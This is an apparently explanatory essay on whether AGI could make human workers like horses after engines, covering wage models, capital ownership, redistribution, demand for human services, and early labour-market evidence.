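Suppose replicating an hour of a nurse's work takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could produce 3 cents of output elsewhere. The nurse then earns $30 an hour. Some less essential work, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, may stay entirely human, but it pays less than it would cost to replicate, since otherwise firms would automate it too. Output keeps growing with computing power while wages level off, so the labour share of income falls towards zero.

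Cheaper AI need not drive wages to nothing. If better software halves the computing power needed for nursing alone, the nurse's pay can fall from $30 to $15. If it halves the computing power needed for every task, each unit of computing power also produces twice as much, so the pay stays at $30. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as before.

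That result requires human skill and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies would bid against it for both. Horses faced a similar problem, because a farm without engines needed farmhands whose time was worth more on a tractor. Restrepo thinks AI would ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy. Barnett is much more pessimistic about wages than Restrepo or Smith, but all three see the same danger if people and AIs need the same resources.

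Wages can fall well before AI reaches that level. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and AIs, and finds that even AI no better than an average person can lower wages without reducing employment. People can remain worth hiring alongside superintelligence if their pay reflects their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing power, but that pay must also be at least as good as their alternatives.

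### Can people keep moving to new tasks?

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) answer Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Railways, steamboats and cranes replaced many workers in the late nineteenth century, but they also created work for machinists, conductors and managers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American occupations with more new job titles in 1980 grew faster over the next 35 years. They estimate that this extra growth corresponds to about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs added in that time. This is a correlation, so it can't show how many of those jobs would have appeared anyway.

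They also explain why automation and new tasks might stay in balance. When machines take over a task, labour becomes cheaper. That makes it less profitable to automate the next task and more profitable to create new tasks for people.

But the balance can break if capital stays cheap enough compared with wages. Firms then have too little reason to create human tasks and end up automating everything, which the two economists compare to Leontief's "horse equilibrium". An earlier summary, *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), adds that workers' prospects would worsen permanently if inventing ways to automate became easier than inventing new tasks. AGI as Barnett defines it would do more damage still, because a company could give a new kind of work to an AI from the first day.

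The contrast with horses is also less sharp than they suggest. Railways created work for horses around stations, so horses would have seemed good at finding new tasks until lorries could do those tasks as well.

### How fast would people's tools have to improve?

If people can't count on new tasks, they may still be able to count on better tools, as Tabarrok argues. In the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the author sketches a small model of how much better those tools would have to get. Total output is

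Y = A_h L^a K_h^(1−a) + A_r K_r

The part before the plus sign is what L people produce using an amount K_h of capital. The rest is what robots worth K_r produce by themselves. A_h and A_r measure how good the two technologies are. The wage follows in three steps:

1. Investors move capital to wherever it earns more, so it must earn the same in both uses: (1−a) A_h (L/K_h)^a = A_r.
2. Rearranging gives the capital behind each worker: K_h/L = ((1−a) A_h/A_r)^(1/a). Better robots reduce it.
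3. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a A_h (K_h/L)^(1−a), which is proportional to A_h (A_h/A_r)^((1−a)/a).

If A_h grows at g_h and A_r at g_r, wages grow at (g_h − (1−a) g_r)/a. Economists traditionally put a at about 2/3. If robots improve by 10% a year and human technology by 2%, wages fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. If human technology improves by 4%, wages rise by 1% a year. Wages hold steady if it improves by about 3.3%, well above the 1% to 2% that the author treats as normal. He guesses that the technology horses worked with hardly changed between 1910 and 1960. With g_h at zero and robots still improving 10% a year, wages would fall by 5% a year.

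Nobody in the model loses a job. Wages fall because investors would rather buy robots than equip workers. Even when wages rise, the capital each worker uses shrinks by 9% a year.

The model assumes that people and robots make the same single product, that robots need no human help, and that capital moves freely between the two and is plentiful enough for both. It also assumes that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers and that land and energy are never scarce, though scarcity would make wages lower. The model treats the two rates of improvement as unrelated, which may be too pessimistic, because AI that designs better robots could also design better tools for people. But if human work came to rely more on equipment, so that a fell from 2/3 to 1/2, people's tools would have to improve by 5% a year to keep wages level.

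## Do ownership, spending and votes set people apart from horses?

A horse had no income apart from its work, but people can stop working and still have an income, as a retired teacher with a pension does. People who use the horse analogy tend to equate losing work with losing income. Falling wages would harm people much less if they owned some of the machines, if they voted themselves a share of the proceeds, or if customers kept paying for human work that a machine could do.

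### Horses were capital goods

In a Digitopoly post replying to Grey's video, Joshua Gans pointed out that economists would count a horse as capital, like a cart, and not as labour. So when engines replaced horses, one capital good replaced another. People who had invested in horses lost some of their money, and people who had invested in wheels did well. A carter could sell the horse, buy a lorry and stay in business.

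A worker is in the position of both the carter and the horse, because workers rent out their own labour. A carter could sell his horse and buy a machine with the money, but workers can't sell off their labour. No owner decides whether to keep or breed them, though, so a fall in the value of human work wouldn't shrink the population, as happened to horses when engines replaced them.

Gans added that people, unlike horses, are customers. If robots can make a product for less than an unemployed person thinks it is worth, but that person has no income, a sale is lost. Gans doubts that this would happen on a large scale under capitalism. He expects someone, most obviously the government, to make sure that the unemployed can pay.

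Several readers disagreed in the comments. One imagined robots turning $1,000 of raw materials into a product worth $1,500, and noted that someone with ten cents can't buy it, however much they want it. Another argued that a firm saves a whole wage when it replaces a worker, while the loss of that worker's spending is spread across all firms. No firm therefore has a reason to keep staff just to sustain demand. A government could tax and redistribute, as Gans expects, but that would depend on politics, not the market.

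Firms might also find customers other than people, such as AI agents. *Don't write off human labor yet* quotes a 2019 paper by the economist Anton Korinek, who argues that an economy needs enough total demand but that it doesn't have to come from humans. In Korinek's model, the human population falls to zero unless people have strong protection, such as secure property rights over resources reserved for them.

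### Who would pay more for a robot?

Gans also questioned the assumption that employers would own the robots. His argument is easier to follow with some invented numbers:

1. A robot working alone brings in $120 a day, and a worker using the same robot brings in $150.
2. If the worker buys the robot, the two still need the employer's premises and customers. Worker and employer split the $150, with $90 for the worker and $60 for the employer.
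3. If the employer buys the robot, the employer keeps all $120 and the worker gets nothing.
4. Owning the robot is therefore worth $90 a day to the worker, who would otherwise have nothing. It is worth only $60 to the employer, who would otherwise have $60 anyway.

The worker should outbid the employer, but only because the worker adds an extra $30, a condition Gans doesn't state. If the robot could bring in $150 by itself, owning it would be worth $90 a day to either of them. If a person slowed it down, the employer would offer more. The argument therefore applies to tools that need a skilled user, but not to AGI that can work without one.

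Displaced workers may also be unable to afford a robot, as readers of the post objected. Richer buyers can get robots first, which lowers workers' incomes and makes it harder for workers to buy their own. Another reader answered that people without savings can borrow, lease or pay in instalments if the machine earns back its cost. That seems right as long as the worker can earn more with the robot than anyone else could. Once the worker adds nothing, a lender has no reason to choose the worker over a company.

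Gans gives two examples of workers who ended up with the machine that took over their task. The washing machine usually went to the person who did the household's washing, and journalists took up Google for research they had once done by hand. Both are loose comparisons to losing a job. Most people who washed at home were unpaid, so the machine cost them no wages. Journalists use Google but don't own it, as one reader remarked, so its profits go to somebody else.

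### Capital, votes and revolt

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all private wealth, directly or through things like pension funds. Income that moves from wages to machines therefore still goes to people, but not necessarily to those who lost the wages. They quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of total wealth. Credit Suisse estimated that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

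Their model for spreading ownership is Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. In 2014 this was $1,884. Nobody could live on that. To replace wages with $20,000 a year, a fund earning 4% would need $500,000 of capital per person. Alaskans approved their fund by two to one, but they were sharing out money that the state was already collecting. Voters who wanted a dividend from AI would first have to take the money from its owners.

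Brynjolfsson and McAfee, like Leontief, expect people to use their votes. Voters already influence the minimum wage, and they could restrict technologies that destroy jobs. How well this works may depend on how quickly the jobs disappear. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a rapid rise in unemployment of even two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency, and that governments showed during the pandemic how fast they can spend in one. He is more worried about gradual job losses, which never produce the crisis that would make a legislature act. Automatic exchanges, for example, took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace American telephone operators, who mostly found other work at lower pay.

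Patel also pointed out that a government trying to compensate people who lost jobs to AI can't easily tell who they are. Even if it could, voters earning ordinary wages might not agree to pay a laid-off software engineer $200,000 a year to match the engineer's old salary.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if voting fails. They mention Occupy Wall Street and the Greek protests against austerity, but Greece's austerity went on for years afterwards. Strikes have usually been more effective for workers, but a strike only hurts an employer who needs their labor.

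Brynjolfsson and McAfee also forecast in 2015 that machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and they were right. Imas told Patel that the share of prime-age people in work in 2026 was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. One reason for the forecast was people's lead in common sense and new ideas, but that reason is weaker now because the lead has narrowed a great deal in creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge AI art, cites experiments in which readers could no longer tell AI-written poems from human ones. The other reason was that people have some wants that only another person can satisfy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy, and economists have argued about it a good deal since.

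### Can every purchase lose its human work?

In *You are not a horse*, Brian Albrecht (2026), chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that demand for human labour can reach zero only if human work disappears from every stage of producing everything people buy. He uses Leontief's own method of tracing a purchase back through its suppliers. A cup of coffee, for example, contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. The essay draws on a working paper that Albrecht describes as mostly basic accounting.

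His accounting comes down to one line:

total labour income = total spending × (share of spending on things that contain human work) × (share of their price that pays for that work)

Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, including software, law, medicine and most management. The other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care, skilled trades and live performance, and at least 30% of that money pays for human work. The labour share is then at least 4.5% (0.15 × 0.30).

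Albrecht stresses that a smaller share of a larger economy can still be a good income. If labour's share fell from about 60% now to just under 5%, output would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total labour income the same. That would take about 130 years at 2% growth a year and 27 years at 10%.

He calls 4.5% "the absolute lowest possible bound", but it is only as reliable as the 15% he uses to calculate it. The table keeps his figure of 30% and varies the 15%.

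| Share of spending that still buys human work | Labour share | Growth in output needed to keep total labour income level |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5% | 13 times |
| 5% | 1.5% | 40 times |
| 1% | 0.3% | 200 times |

Albrecht also takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. Even demand for horses never fell that far. It fell by nearly 90% on American farms, which was enough for the analogy. Someone can therefore accept all of Albrecht's arithmetic and still believe that most people could lose their living.

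His historical case is better. When goods became cheaper, people spent much of the savings on services, where more of each dollar goes to workers. Services now make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending, whereas in 1929 most of it went to goods. He cites work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If that continues, money saved through AI should go to whatever people want more of as they get richer, which so far has been services provided by other people.

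Albrecht's other historical example is less comforting. Power looms cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that demand grew and textile employment rose for decades. Then demand stopped growing fast enough to offset the labour saved, and employment fell, a rise and fall similar to that of horse numbers.

### Would customers still want a person?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that richer customers might keep paying for people. He describes a "relational sector" in which the person is part of what the customer buys, as with a teacher or a therapist. He opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is much wider for things like restaurant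 meals and education.

Imas thinks part of the explanation is that people want what others can't have. He and Kristof Madarasz found in experiments that people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. The product was the same, and because the buyers were anonymous, they couldn't have been showing off.

He and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. Participants bid real money for art prints, some for a print described as human-made and others for one described as AI-made. The researchers also varied whether there was a single copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of the human-made print and 21% to the value of the AI-made one. These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not how much more people pay for human art. If both prints sold for $50 when there were many copies, a unique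 one would sell for $72 if human-made and $60.50 if AI-made.

Imas's essay doesn't give the number of participants or the margin of error for this result. In the interview with Patel, Imas described the comparison as one copy against 500 and said the number of copies made no difference for the AI print, which doesn't fit the 21%. The effect also depends on there being few copies, so it may not apply to nurses or baristas, who serve many people a day.

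In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay or work just as much to finish it. Evidently, people won't always pay more for work they rate more highly.

Customers also have to know who did the work. *Beauty Is Human* analysed 11,123 people's answers to an online test with 24 human-made and 26 AI-made pictures. People tended to choose a favourite that they believed a human had made, but AI had made the two pictures they chose most often. An artist selling online can easily lose this premium to a machine, while a waiter or nurse in the room is much harder to fake, at least until robots look human.

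Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the fullest argument that this kind of demand won't keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins with a case where it would. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Yet if L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human services is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on each other.

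Trammell gives several reasons why this probably won't happen:

- **Other things stay scarce too.** Land, natural beaches and patented goods would compete for the same money. So would armies, lawsuits and advertising, where each side wants more than its rival however much it already has.
- **Human services take time.** An evening at a concert is an evening away from something else, and machines may make the something else far better. Trammell's example is a ride on a slow, bumpy horse, which most people would refuse today even if it were free.
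- **Inventors keep adding new goods.** Original Coca-Cola had more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% now, because rivals and Coca-Cola itself brought out so many other drinks. Likewise, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead people invented cars and smartphones.
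- **Rich people can compete by investing.** Owning a rocket company brings status as well as hiring a large household staff does, and the money goes into capital.

The point about new goods matters most because it also weakens the evidence from rich households. At any given time, the rich spend a larger part of their budgets on human work. But the labour share in the United States fell as the country became richer, according to a study by Joachim Hubmer that both economists cite. New technology created uses for capital faster than higher incomes created demand for labour.

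Imas replies that singers and artists are the wrong example. Care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, and he expects people to want a human in many of those jobs even after machines take over the rest of the work. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI but still deliver the news in person. He accepts that the labour share may fall but doesn't expect it to approach zero.

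The 50 million are a weak guide to how many would keep their jobs, though. Families pay a nurse today partly for kindness and partly because nobody else can change the dressing, so we can't tell from their spending how much they would pay for the kindness alone. Imas told Patel that economists don't yet have the data to answer this, and would have to ask customers, task by task, what they would pay for the same service with and without a person. There is similar demand for horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but it supports far fewer animals than farm work did.

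Trammell's conclusion is about labour's share of income, and he thinks wages could rise even as that share falls, as they do in Restrepo's model. But if a few people own most of the machines, everyone else's pay depends on how many teachers, cooks and nurses those owners want to hire.

### The labour market so far

Albrecht's main evidence from the present is that industries that buy the most software relative to their size pay 67% of their value added to workers, against 55% for those that buy the least. So decades of heavy spending on software have not driven people out of these industries. But software firms and banks may buy a lot of software because they employ many office workers who need it, in which case the software didn't cause the high labour share. Nearly all of that software also needed a person to operate it, and AGI would remove that need. Albrecht also cites an official projection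 that the number of American software developers will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034, but a projection doesn't measure what AI has done.

Studies of individual firms find AI replacing people. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), the businesses most exposed to AI spent about 3 cents on it for every dollar they cut from labour spending. The paper warns that this doesn't mean AI will replace labour across the economy. Someone can still spend the other 97 cents, perhaps on other workers, and data on one firm's costs don't show where that money goes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures some of these wider effects. It found that AI strongly replaced labour in particular tasks but had only a modest effect on total employment, because the firms that adopted it grew and hired.

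The near-record employment rate of 2026 is weak evidence about what comes next, because the number of horses and mules on American farms was also at a record just before its long fall. The number of foals fell earlier, and the nearest equivalent for people is probably hiring. Job advertisements have fallen more in occupations where AI can do much of the work, according to Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. But the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and some researchers think rising interest rates explain its timing better.
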